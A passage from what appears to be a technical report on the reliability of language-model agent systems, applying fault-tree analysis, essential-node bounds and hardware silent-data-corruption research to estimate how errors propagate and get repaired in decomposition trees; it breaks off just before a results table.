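Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the beta-factor model treats reviewers with no components in common as independent, although all of them may fail on a difficult case. Language models do appear to find the same cases difficult. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems on one mathematics benchmark.

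### Trees that do not fit the method

Standard cut-set analysis assumes that once a cut set has occurred, the top event occurs whatever else goes wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues make this a rule for constructing fault trees, the "No Miracles Rule", which forbids analysts from counting on an unexpected failure to block another one.

Decomposition trees can break the rule when errors cancel. For example, if the question is whether two inspectors reached the same verdict, misreading both verdicts still gives the right answer. An ordinary fault tree would treat either misreading as fatal and, at error rates of 5%, give a failure probability of 9.75% instead of the correct 9.5%. The more general notion of a *prime implicant* covers such cases because it can include the condition that some event does not occur. Here the prime implicants are "first misread, second correct" and "first correct,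 second misread". Some of the programs that Vesely and colleagues review could find prime implicants, but MOCUS could not.

A more basic difficulty is that the fault tree of a question may depend on the true answers to its subquestions. For example, if the question is whether all three spans of a bridge are sound and they are, the tree has three minimal cut sets of size one. If two spans are unsound, it has none of that size. An analyst therefore cannot tell which fault tree applies without already knowing the answer. The analyst can instead calculate the failure probability for each possible state of the spans and average the results, weighted by how likely each state is.

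Basic events also have only two values, so an error either occurs or does not. Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to model. Estimates that are added together have the same problem, because an event such as "the estimate is more than 8 tonnes too high" leaves out smaller errors that are fatal only in combination.

Finally, the analyst has to know the structure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* observes that classical risk assessment requires people to identify most ways a system can fail in advance, so it is poorly suited to language models in open-ended settings. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that an AI system can create new paths to failure that nobody has diagrammed. An agent that decides how to split a question as it works presents a simpler version of this problem, because the analyst can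 draw its tree only after the run.

### A fault tree for language-model agents

The method suits an AI system better when people fix the system's structure beforehand. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) analysed a pipeline that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the substance's web page, a second captures it as images, and a third reads the statements from the images. They replaced the third agent with a majority vote of three models, then calculated the vote's reliability from each model's error rate. The calculation used a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, which encoded the same kind of failure logic as a fault tree.

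On substances with two or more hazard statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. The three models' majority vote was wrong in 1 of 70 runs. The vote was much more accurate than the weakest model but not clearly more accurate than the strongest, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. The experiment used only nine substances, each many times, so it cannot establish whether the vote or the best single model is more reliable.

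Assuming independent errors, Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that the vote would fail with a probability between 3.6% and 6.2%. Fitting the same statistical model to the actual votes gave 1.2% to 5.0%. The ranges overlap, but the calculation was somewhat pessimistic. It counted any two wrong models as a failed vote, whereas the real vote was taken statement by statement. If two models each leave out a different statement, both statements still get two votes and the result is right.

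Their analysis also included the possibility that the voting step fails, which the bridge calculation left out. That step is a single point of failure, and adding more models does not protect against it. In the bridge tree, combining three measurements gives a more reliable figure for the strength than a single measurement only if the combining step is wrong less than 4.3% of the time. The earlier agents in the chemical pipeline are also single points of failure, because all three models read the same captured page and a vote among them cannot correct a page that belongs to the wrong substance.

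## Critical-path length against total node count

The all-or-nothing formula raises p to the power N, the total number of nodes. Either of two smaller numbers could replace N. One is the length of the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before it. The other is the number of essential nodes, the tree's single points of failure.

The critical-path length can be much smaller than the total node count. If every question has four subquestions and there are five levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 nodes, but a path from the root to a leaf has only six. Suppose each node errs independently 0.1% of the time. If all the nodes are essential, the root answer is right with probability 0.999^1,365, or 25.5%. If only the nodes on one path are essential and errors elsewhere are harmless, the probability is 0.999^6, or 99.4%.

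### What the critical path measures

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) defines the critical path of a network of language-model calls as the path with the longest total running time. Calls off that path do not delay the answer but still cost money, so a system can be both fast and expensive.

Running time is a poor guide to how many results have to be right. Adding 1,024 numbers by keeping a running total takes 1,023 additions, and each must wait for the one before it. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the pairs' sums, and so on also takes 1,023 additions, but many can be done at the same time, so the critical path is only ten additions long. The total depends on every addition with either method. If each addition independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 35.9% in both cases.

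Agent systems can shorten their critical paths in a similar way. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that running independent steps in parallel cut the average critical path from 4.36 to 2.82 steps on the easiest tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and from 8.92 to 4.38 on the hardest. This saves time, but the answer still depends on all the same results.

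### When one path is enough

All 1,365 nodes are essential if every combining rule is an AND and every true subanswer is yes. The opposite extreme is a search for something that people can recognise once they have it. Suppose the root question is where to find the record of a bridge's past repair. Each node above the leaves divides its part of the archive among four others, and the record is in a box assigned to one leaf. The only essential nodes are that leaf, which has to find the record, and the five nodes above it, which have to pass it on.

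The other 1,359 nodes cannot miss the record, since it isn't in their boxes, but they can send up a wrong one. If each does so 0.1% of the time, at least one wrong record reaches the root in 74% of runs, so someone at the root has to check what arrives. If that check accepts 1% of wrong records, and any acceptance spoils the answer, reliability drops from the six-node figure of 99.4% to 98.1%. The six-node figure is therefore about right if the search has a good check, but far too high without one.

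Search agents built on language models also take many steps that their answers do not depend on. In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that six open-source agents averaged 30 to 39 rounds of tool use per question on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. To separate useful steps from wasted ones, they had a strong model read finished runs backwards from the final answer and mark a step as critical if it supplied or preserved evidence that later critical steps did not supply.

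They then trained an agent with a bonus for correct runs in which a larger share of the steps was critical. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the average number of rounds on BrowseComp from 31.0 to 26.3, while accuracy barely changed, from 36.2% to 35.7%. Another method, which rewards an agent for using its tools less, cut the rounds to 21.2 but lowered accuracy to 29.4%, so the choice of which steps to drop matters. However, the labels are still a model's judgement about evidence, because nobody altered the steps to see whether the answer would change. A critical step also may not be essential, since the agent might have found the same evidence elsewhere.

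### Proofs in trees of ORs and ANDs

Many trees lie between these extremes. Suppose a town asks whether any of four contractors qualifies for a job. To qualify, a contractor must meet four criteria. Any one of four documents is enough to show that a criterion is met, and a document is valid only if four details in it are all correct. The tree has 4^4 = 256 leaves, and its rules from the root down are OR, AND, OR, AND.

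A yes at the root requires correct subanswers at only 16 of the 256 leaves. One qualified contractor is enough, with one valid document for each of four criteria and four details per document (1 × 4 × 1 × 4 = 16). Those leaves are a *proof* because if all 16 subanswers are yes, the root answer is yes whatever the other 240 are.

Ambainis, Childs and colleagues (2009), in *The quantum query complexity of certification*, give the general result. They write the tree with NAND rules, which are ANDs with the output reversed, since two levels of NAND do the same work as an OR above an AND. A NAND with d inputs outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 as soon as one input is 0. If C₀(k) and C₁(k) are the numbers of leaves that settle a 0 or a 1 at the top of a k-level tree, then

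C₀(k) = d × C₁(k − 1) and C₁(k) = C₀(k − 1),

with both equal to 1 for a single leaf. When the number of levels is even, both come to exactly the square root of the number of leaves.

Suppose each leaf is wrong 1% of the time, independently, and the combining steps make no errors. The all-or-nothing model gives a reliability of 0.99^256, or 7.6%. But if the true answer is yes, the tree is right whenever the 16 leaves of one proof are right, so its reliability is at least 0.99^16, or 85%.

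This is a lower bound because AND and OR are monotone, so no answer outside the proof, right or wrong, can turn the root's yes into a no. A second proof can also keep the root at yes when the first one fails. Reliability rises to 97.8% if two contractors qualify, each with one valid document per criterion, and to 99.4% if only one qualifies but has two valid documents per criterion. Both cases have 32 leaves in valid documents. The spare documents help more because each can replace a misjudged document for the same criterion, whereas the second contractor helps only if the town gets all 16 of that contractor's details right.

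A true answer of no needs its own calculation. To show that nobody qualifies, the town must find, for each of four contractors, one criterion that none of four documents establishes, and one incorrect detail in each of those documents. That also takes 4 × 1 × 4 × 1 = 16 leaves, but the true subanswers are all no. The relevant error is accepting an incorrect detail, which may be more common than rejecting a correct one. If it happens 5% of the time, the lower bound on the probability of getting a true no right is 0.95^16, or 44%.

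A yes and a no can also need different numbers of leaves. Suppose each detail is itself an OR, because any of four sources can confirm it. The tree then has five levels and 1,024 leaves. A yes still needs only 16 leaves, but a no needs 64, so at a 1% error rate the bounds are 85% for a yes and 53% for a no.

Proofs grow as a tree gets deeper. With eight alternating levels and four inputs per rule, a proof needs 256 of the 65,536 leaves, which brings the lower bound back down to 7.6%.

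### A bound from essential nodes

A similar bound holds for trees with other combining rules. Nicolini (2026), in *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems*, considers a set of nodes chosen so that whenever the root is wrong, at least one node in the set has failed. The probability that the root is wrong is then at most the sum of those nodes' failure probabilities.

The derivation is short. Let F₁ to F_m be the failures of the m nodes in the set. Every run with a wrong root contains at least one of these failures, so

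P(root wrong) ≤ P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_m) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F_m).

The second step is the *union bound*, which holds because the sum, like the sum over minimal cut sets, can overcount runs but not undercount them. Neither step assumes independent failures. The 16 leaves of a contractors' proof form such a set, so the bound on the failure probability is 16 × 1% = 16%. The reliability is therefore at least 84% even if the errors are dependent, while the 85% figure requires independence.

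Nicolini calls the nodes in such a set essential, including those whose errors are not fatal by themselves. In the tree for closing the town's bridge, only an error at leaf a is fatal by itself, but the set must include other leaves too. The set {a, b1, b2, c1} works because it contains at least one member of every minimal cut set, so the verdict is right whenever all four leaves are. If each leaf is wrong 5% of the time, the verdict is wrong at least 5% of the time, because of errors at a, and at most 20%, the sum of the four error rates. Its reliability is therefore between 80% and 95% however the errors depend on one another, and 94.1% if they are independent.

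Nicolini distinguishes three ways a node can fail: splitting a question badly, getting a wrong answer from a child, and combining the children's answers wrongly. The count should therefore include the nodes that combine answers. The contractors' proof then has 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 26 nodes, and if each fails 1% of the time, the guaranteed reliability falls from 84% to 74%.

The bound is useful only when the sum is small. For the tree of 1,365 essential nodes with error rates of 0.1%, the sum is 136.5%, and a bound above 100% rules nothing out. When a system chooses its own tree during the run, the number of essential nodes varies, so Nicolini uses its expected value. If this expected value stays bounded while the error rate at each essential node approaches zero, the reliability of the root approaches 100%, however many other nodes the tree has.

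### The two-rate model

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a related argument about text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common pessimistic argument applies the all-or-nothing formula to them. Arbuzov and colleagues divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and the remaining n − k, which nearby text largely determines. With a separate error rate for each kind, the probability of a correct output is

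P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so reliability would depend mainly on how k grows with n. If k grows like the logarithm of n, reliability falls as a power of n. If k grows like √n, reliability falls as a stretched exponential, which is slower than an ordinary exponential. If k stops growing, reliability becomes constant.

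The same patterns appear in trees when n stands for the number of nodes. The table assumes ten key steps at n = 100, a 1% error rate at each key step and no errors elsewhere.

| Growth of k | Kind of tree | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | All ANDs, all true answers yes | 90.4% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
| Like √n | Alternating ORs and ANDs, one proof | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
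| Like log n | Search that rests on one path | 90.4% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
| None | Fixed number of essential nodes | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

How reliability changes with n depends on which row applies, and the evidence for the lower three is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation", and say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their main evidence that k is small is a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but it is still a hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n. If the share stays at 9% as texts get longer, k grows in proportion to n and reliability still falls exponentially, though more slowly than if every token were key.

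The second factor also stays close to 1 only if e_non falls quickly as the number of tokens grows. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are key and have a 1% error rate, and the others have a 0.01% error rate, the key tokens are all correct with probability 36.6% and the others with probability 37.2%. The supposedly harmless tokens therefore do almost as much damage as the key ones, and if e_non stays fixed at any value above zero, they eventually do most of the damage.

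The model is also about tokens, and a single subanswer may contain hundreds of them. One wrong word doesn't necessarily make the subanswer wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues leave the link between token errors and errors in an agent's reasoning steps to future work.

Data on AI agents might seem to support the model's middle pattern. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) withdraws an earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. The paper instead fits success against task length with a stretched exponential, in which the logarithm of the success rate falls roughly with length to the power 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for humans. A power of 0.5 would match the √n row.

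*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot establish what happens inside a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure at every step and the other half a 5% risk. The average success rate is 79% after 10 steps. If every task had the same constant risk, that rate would fall to 10% after 100 steps. In the mixture it falls only to 46%, because nearly all the tasks that have not yet failed are easy ones, even though the risk within each task stayed constant. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant risk but differed in difficulty, the fitted power was 0.53. The curves are therefore compatible with tasks in which every step is essential.

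### Long tasks in which every step counts

Some long tasks have many essential nodes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tackles a puzzle with more than a million moves, all of them essential. Multiplying long numbers is a more ordinary example. In *The Architecture of Errors*, a sequel to the two-rate paper, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) accept that practically every node in such a multiplication is a hard decision, so their model reduces to the all-or-nothing one. They concede that reliability remains hard to achieve whenever the number of hard decisions grows with the length of the task. This may be the case for agents, on which their framework is untested.

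GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication, which the sequel cites, falls faster than a fixed error rate predicts. It was 59% with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit ones. The number of digit-by-digit products grows from 9 to 16, so a fixed error rate per product would have given a four-digit accuracy of about 0.59^(16/9), or 39%.

One explanation is that each step is less reliable in a longer task. *seqBench* (2025) found that models were substantially more likely to make a mistake at an early step, such as the fifth, when the problem had 80 steps than when it had 20. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports that accuracy per step does not stay constant in long tasks. For repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small errors in the model's attention add up until they cross a threshold and produce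 a wrong token.

Zhao tested the effect directly with a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds the next. The chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, and their first 24 steps were identical. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b.

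For such tasks, the number of essential nodes and the error rate at each node can rise together. In that case, even p^N overestimates the chance of success if p was measured on short tasks. Splitting the work can undo the rise in the error rate. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the model failed in 1.4% to 4.6% of cases per block of six steps, about as often as on the first 24 steps of a short chain. However, all 48 steps remain essential, and someone has to check that the result handed over at step 24 is correct.

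## Masked faults and silent corruption in computer hardware

Little evidence exists on how many nodes of a decomposition tree are essential. Hardware engineers have better data on the equivalent question for processors, because they have for decades measured what share of wrong bits changes a program's output.

### Soft errors and the layers that stop them

A *soft error* is a wrong bit in a chip that has no lasting damage. The usual cause is a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, which frees electric charge as it passes through the silicon. Enough charge can flip a stored bit. In 2000, Sun Microsystems acknowledged that such particles striking unprotected memory had caused random crashes of its flagship servers at major customers' sites.

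Most strikes have no such effect. Some hit the logic between storage cells and produce a brief voltage pulse. *Logical masking* stops the pulse at a gate whose other input already fixes the output, as a 0 does at an AND gate. An AND rule masks a wrong subanswer in the same way. *Electrical masking* occurs when the pulse weakens from gate to gate until it dies out. *Timing masking* occurs when the pulse reaches a storage cell while the cell is not recording its input.

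A wrong bit that the circuit does not mask may still not affect the program. The program may overwrite the value before using it. Processors also predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards that work, along with any errors in it. A wrong bit in the branch predictor, which makes these predictions, can slow the program but cannot make its output wrong.

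In a 2003 simulation of a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2, only about 45% of completed instructions could affect the output of the test programs. Another 26% did nothing except align the others in memory, and about 20% computed results that had no effect on the output.

### The architectural vulnerability factor

The Intel team that ran this simulation defined the *architectural vulnerability factor* (AVF) of a processor structure as the probability that a wrong bit in it causes an error in the program's final output. The AVF of the branch predictor is 0%. That of the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, is effectively 100%. Most structures fall in between, because a storage cell holds a relevant bit at some moments and an irrelevant one at others.

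If strikes are equally likely to hit any bit at any time, then

AVF = average number of relevant bits in the structure / total number of bits in the structure.

The team treated every bit as relevant unless they could show that it wasn't, so their figures are upper bounds.

Little's law, from queueing theory, gives a quick estimate of the average. The average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate times the average time they stay. The simulated processor had an instruction queue with 64 places, where instructions wait to run. In one test program, 0.23 relevant instructions arrived per clock cycle and each stayed relevant for 92 cycles, so they filled about 21 places on average, or 33% of the queue. In another program, 1.23 arrived per cycle but stayed relevant for only 17 cycles, which gave the same 33% exposure.

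Averaged over all the test programs, this estimate gives 19% for the instruction queue. A full bit-by-bit count gives 28%, because an irrelevant instruction contains some relevant bits. For example, a flip in the bits that specify where to store a useless result could make it overwrite a useful one. The AVF of the execution units, which do the arithmetic, was only 9%, because instructions spend less time there than in the queue and some of the units are often idle.

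To get a structure's failure rate, engineers multiply its raw fault rate by its AVF. The instruction queue had about 6,400 bits, and typical raw rates at the time started at 0.001 faults per bit per billion hours. At that rate, the queue causes

6,400 × 0.001 × 0.28 = 1.8 output errors per billion hours.

That is one error in about 64,000 years for a single machine, or one every eight months across 100,000 machines. If every wrong bit were fatal, the 100,000 machines would have an error every two months. Adding these products over all structures gives the whole chip's failure rate, which designers use to decide whether they need more protection and where to put it.

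### What happens to an injected fault

Another way to measure masking is *fault injection*. Engineers flip bits on purpose, run the program, and compare its output with that of a fault-free run. They sort the results into a few standard outcomes, which correspond roughly to the kinds of error in a tree.

| Outcome | What happens | Closest counterpart in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | The output is the same as without the fault | Inconsequential error |
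| Corrected | The hardware or software restores the right value | Recoverable error that someone repairs |
| Detected but uncorrectable | The program stops or crashes | Recoverable error if someone can redo the step; otherwise there is no root answer |
| Silent data corruption | The program finishes with a different output and no warning | Fatal or degrading error |

Designers tolerate crashes far more readily than silent corruption. For systems built on its Power4 processor, IBM aimed for at most one silent corruption in 1,000 years, but accepted a system crash from a detected error every 25 years and an application crash every 10.

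Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, ran such a campaign on six small language models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. For each fault, they chose a random instruction executed by the graphics processor (GPU) and flipped a random bit in one of the values that the instruction read. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight faults per run.

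A single fault was masked in 78.3% of runs. In the other 21.7%, the program crashed or its output changed. Chai and colleagues counted any change in the model's text, even a single token, as silent corruption, so some of the changed outputs may still have been acceptable.

With eight faults, 85.6% of runs were abnormal. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of doing harm, the figure would be 1 − 0.783^8, or 85.9%. The exponential formula of the all-or-nothing model therefore fits these data well if p is the probability that a fault is harmless. Masking slows the decline in reliability, but the decline is still exponential in the number of faults.

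### Defective chips in large fleets

Soft errors happen to healthy chips, but in 2021 Google and Facebook (now Meta) reported that some chips in their very large data centres were defective and occasionally miscalculated without any sign of trouble. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google found a few of these "mercurial" processor cores per several thousand machines. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of processors with such errors.

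A 2025 Google paper, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues), estimates that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data because of defects that manufacturers' tests missed. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies, Meta also puts the rate at about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for soft errors from cosmic rays.

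A defective chip also produces wrong outputs repeatedly. The median rate among the processors Mitra and colleagues tested was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. By comparison, 200,000 unprotected bits with the raw fault rate used above would receive 200 strikes per billion hours, most of which would be masked.

These defective chips are hard to detect. On one of Google's server platforms, tests between installation and first use caught only 12% of the defective machines. Another 10% were caught only by checks that programmers had built into critical software.

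GPUs have similar problems. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters where ByteDance trains language models. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it, apparently because the circuits had aged. In ByteDance's experience, standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective devices.

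The tests miss these faults because the errors depend on the computation being run. Some GPUs failed only in particular operations or for inputs within a certain numerical range. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the exact computations that had first raised an alarm, some GPUs gave wrong results every time, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

Even when a hardware fault causes a crash, the crash may not show where the fault occurred. In one case, a GPU corrupted a count of how many pieces of text should go to each part of a model. The program crashed a few lines later with an error about mismatched sizes, although the code there was correct. Engineers who see such an error naturally look for a bug at that point in the code. Similarly, when two subanswers in a decomposition tree contradict each other, the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong.

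### Corruption while a language model trains

Training a large language model uses thousands of GPUs for months, so rare faults become routine. Google has estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 GPUs during 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days.

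Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training. Lei and colleagues found the other 15 with a system that checks calculations during training and replays suspicious ones. These checks slowed training by 0.86%. All 18 incidents came from lasting faults that recurred on the same devices, which suggests that soft errors were not the main problem.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied how much harm such faults do. They obtained 15 faulty servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn from use, paired each with a healthy one, and trained identical models on both. Their software made every calculation repeatable, so any difference between the two had to come from the faulty hardware.

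Most of the errors did little harm. In any one training step, they altered the update to the model's weights by at most 5.1% of its size. When models were trained from scratch, the weights on the faulty servers drifted from those on the healthy ones, but the training loss, the usual measure of progress, stayed nearly identical. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most of the models from faulty servers were about as accurate as the one from the healthy server, and their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently.

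On one reading-comprehension task, the training loss jumped on a few faulty servers. When this happened in the middle of training, later steps undid the damage, even though nobody had detected it. On one server the jump came near the end, and the finished model got every test question wrong, while the healthy server's model got 90.8% right. The same faulty server produced normal models on two other tasks. The same defect could therefore be inconsequential or fatal, depending on the task and on how much training remained.

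The size of an error's immediate effect is a poor guide to its lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into two small language models during training, one component at a time. At 1% of training steps, they flipped four bits in each of 100,000 numbers. In a model's attention mechanism, *queries* and *keys* determine which earlier words the model draws on, and *values* carry the content it takes from them. During the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, errors in the values caused some of the largest jumps in loss, but these mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys caused modest jumps but the largest differences at the end of training.

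A wrong query or key is hard to notice because the next step converts the resulting scores into shares of attention, which always add up to 100%. The model attends to the wrong words, but no number becomes suspiciously large. Xia and colleagues therefore calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results, while for most other components they only check for values of abnormal size. These checks and a separate safeguard for the backward pass, which calculates the model's updates, increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76% and kept training close to a run without faults.

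Calculating something twice exposes errors if the same error is unlikely to occur both times. Xia and colleagues assume that faults are transient, in which case this is reasonable to expect. It is less safe to expect from defective chips. One GPU that Zheng and colleagues tested got every matrix multiplication in one number format wrong, so repeating one on the same device might not expose the error.

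A detected fault can be simple to repair. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looked for harmful updates to a language model's weights and recomputed the latest training step whenever they found one. This limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### From bits to subanswers

The most useful thing to borrow from hardware is the method of injecting errors, in this case at different nodes of a tree, and counting how often the root answer changes, rather than assuming that every error is fatal. Researchers have begun to do this with language-model systems. As with processors, the results apply only to the kind of work tested, so a tree that answers legal questions may mask different errors from one that answers engineering questions.

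Injecting one error at a time misses the effects of errors in combination, which matter more in trees than in processors. In a processor, a second fault rarely occurs before the first has been overwritten or done its harm. In the tree for closing the town's bridge, single errors would show that leaf a is essential and that the spare measurements and archive searches mask every other error. One would then predict a wrong verdict 5% of the time when each leaf is wrong 5% of the time, but the true figure is 5.9%. When each leaf is wrong 20% of the time, the prediction would be 20% and the true figure is 31%. Injection campaigns on trees therefore also need runs with several errors, like those of Chai and colleagues.

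The results can show where checking is most useful. Xia and colleagues duplicate only the calculations whose errors are both harmful and hard to detect. The equivalent in a tree would be to get a second answer only where a subanswer strongly influences the root and nobody could recognise an error in it, and to rely on a quick plausibility check elsewhere.

Hardware practice also suggests that a reported failure is better than a silent one. Adding error detection without correction to a chip turns silent corruptions into crashes. A tree can similarly let a node report that it could not find an answer. The parent can then order another archive search if the first comes back empty, but it has no reason to if the first returns the record of the wrong bridge.

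Checking only the final result can miss such errors. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the numbers in a training run by 1% or 10%, the loss at first differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. On real defective GPUs, the first wrong number appeared well before the loss changed. In a decomposition tree, a sensible-looking root answer is likewise weak evidence that the subanswers are right.

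Hardware error rates do not carry over to decomposition trees. In one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues traced the fault to a matrix multiplication with an estimated error rate of two in a billion. A subanswer that is wrong 5% of the time fails 25 million times as often, so masking that makes a processor dependable could leave a large tree almost useless.

Wrong bits also tend to be easier to recognise than a language model's wrong subanswers, which usually look reasonable. The correct result of that matrix multiplication was about −8.58 × 10^20, but the faulty GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity.

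Particle strikes are roughly random, so the AVF can treat every bit and moment alike. This is only an approximation for hardware errors in general. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that when faults were simulated in a GPU's individual logic gates, single-bit flips were a minority and the errors formed regular patterns. Wrong subanswers are probably even more closely related than these hardware errors when every node uses the same model. In this respect a language model resembles a defective chip more than a healthy one hit by cosmic rays, and asking it the same question again is a weaker check than asking a different model.

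Hardware engineers can also detect a fault by replaying a calculation on a healthy chip with the same inputs and in the same order, because the results should match bit for bit. But two sound answers to an open-ended question can differ in wording, emphasis and even conclusion, so someone who injects errors into a tree has to decide which changes in the root answer count as wrong. For hard questions, they may have no correct answer to compare the root answer with.

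## Errors that later steps notice and repair

An error that no combining rule would stop can still be harmless if someone corrects it in time. For example, the drafter of the bridge verdict might notice that the load limit comes from a repealed regulation.

### The stages of a repair

Such a repair can fail at several points. The error has to leave a trace, such as the regulation's date next to the limit. The drafter has to notice the date and then find the cause, which here is one bad lookup but could have been a mistake several levels further down. Whatever the error affected must still be open to change. Finally, enough time or money has to remain for a new lookup, and the new lookup has to be right. The chance of a repair is therefore

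P(repair) = P(trace) × P(noticed) × P(cause found) × P(still changeable) × P(enough budget and a correct fix),

where each probability assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. If each stage succeeds 90% of the time, agents repair 59% of errors, and a 5% error rate becomes a 2.05% rate of unrepaired errors. If one stage succeeds only 20% of the time, perfecting the other four cannot raise the chance of repair above 20%.

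An irreversible action makes the fourth stage impossible. Once the town has demolished the bridge, discovering the outdated limit can only prevent further mistakes. Some irreversible actions remove the first stage too. For example, an agent that overwrites a file may destroy the only evidence that the old contents were different. A subanswer that is only text can be changed until someone acts on it, so this danger mainly concerns trees whose nodes send messages, move money or delete things.

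### How often agents repair their own errors

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted errors and repairs in 1,259 runs by agents that operate desktop software and websites. Two language models labelled the runs, and three researchers checked every label. The resulting dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 without help. In 172 of those cases, the agent showed no identifiable sign of noticing the error. For example, an agent might switch needlessly between two product pages, then pick the right product and move on. The product of stages does not cover such accidental repairs.

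Agents repaired 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. A different model ran the web tasks, and the recordings of those runs lacked screenshots that could have confirmed a repair, so the kind of task may not explain the gap. On the desktop tasks, the repair rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The median repair came two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. When agents noticed an error, they usually did so within about a step, but the time they took to fix it varied more.

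Among the 727 runs with at least one error, the agent completed the task in 60.0% of those where it repaired every error, 18.0% of those where it repaired some, and 20.6% of those where it repaired none. Runs with partial repair did no better than runs with none, probably because a single unrepaired fatal error makes the task fail. If four in five unrepaired errors are fatal, for example, a run with one unrepaired error succeeds 20% of the time, however many others the agent repaired. The partly repaired runs may also have involved harder tasks, since they contain at least two errors and a run without repairs may contain only one. The successes without any repair suggest that a fair number of the errors were inconsequential or only degraded the result.

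These figures are correlations. An easy task or a capable model makes both repair and success more likely, so the gap between 60.0% and 20.6% overstates the effect of repair if the groups differ in task difficulty or model capability. Measuring that effect would require replaying the same run with and without a corrected action. Of the runs in which the agent repaired every known error, 40% still failed. The annotators may have missed some errors, or the repairs may have used up steps that the task needed.

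Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from repairs. After fixing one error, agents fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but 47.5% of later errors of other types. However, the agent had by definition fixed the first error in each pair, so the same-type figure over-represents types that are easy to fix.

### Errors that stay hidden for many steps

ReInBench includes slips that agents can see and correct at once. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied errors that had already ruined a task. They gave six models 184 long tasks on a simulated personal computer and kept a failed run only if the model had failed that task in all three attempts. In each of the 619 runs they kept, annotators identified the decisive error and corrected any earlier slips. Hu and colleagues then replayed the run to a point between 0 and 25 steps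 after the error and let the same model continue. They counted a recovery only if the finished task met every requirement.

The table gives the number of recoveries out of the number of cases, without any hints.

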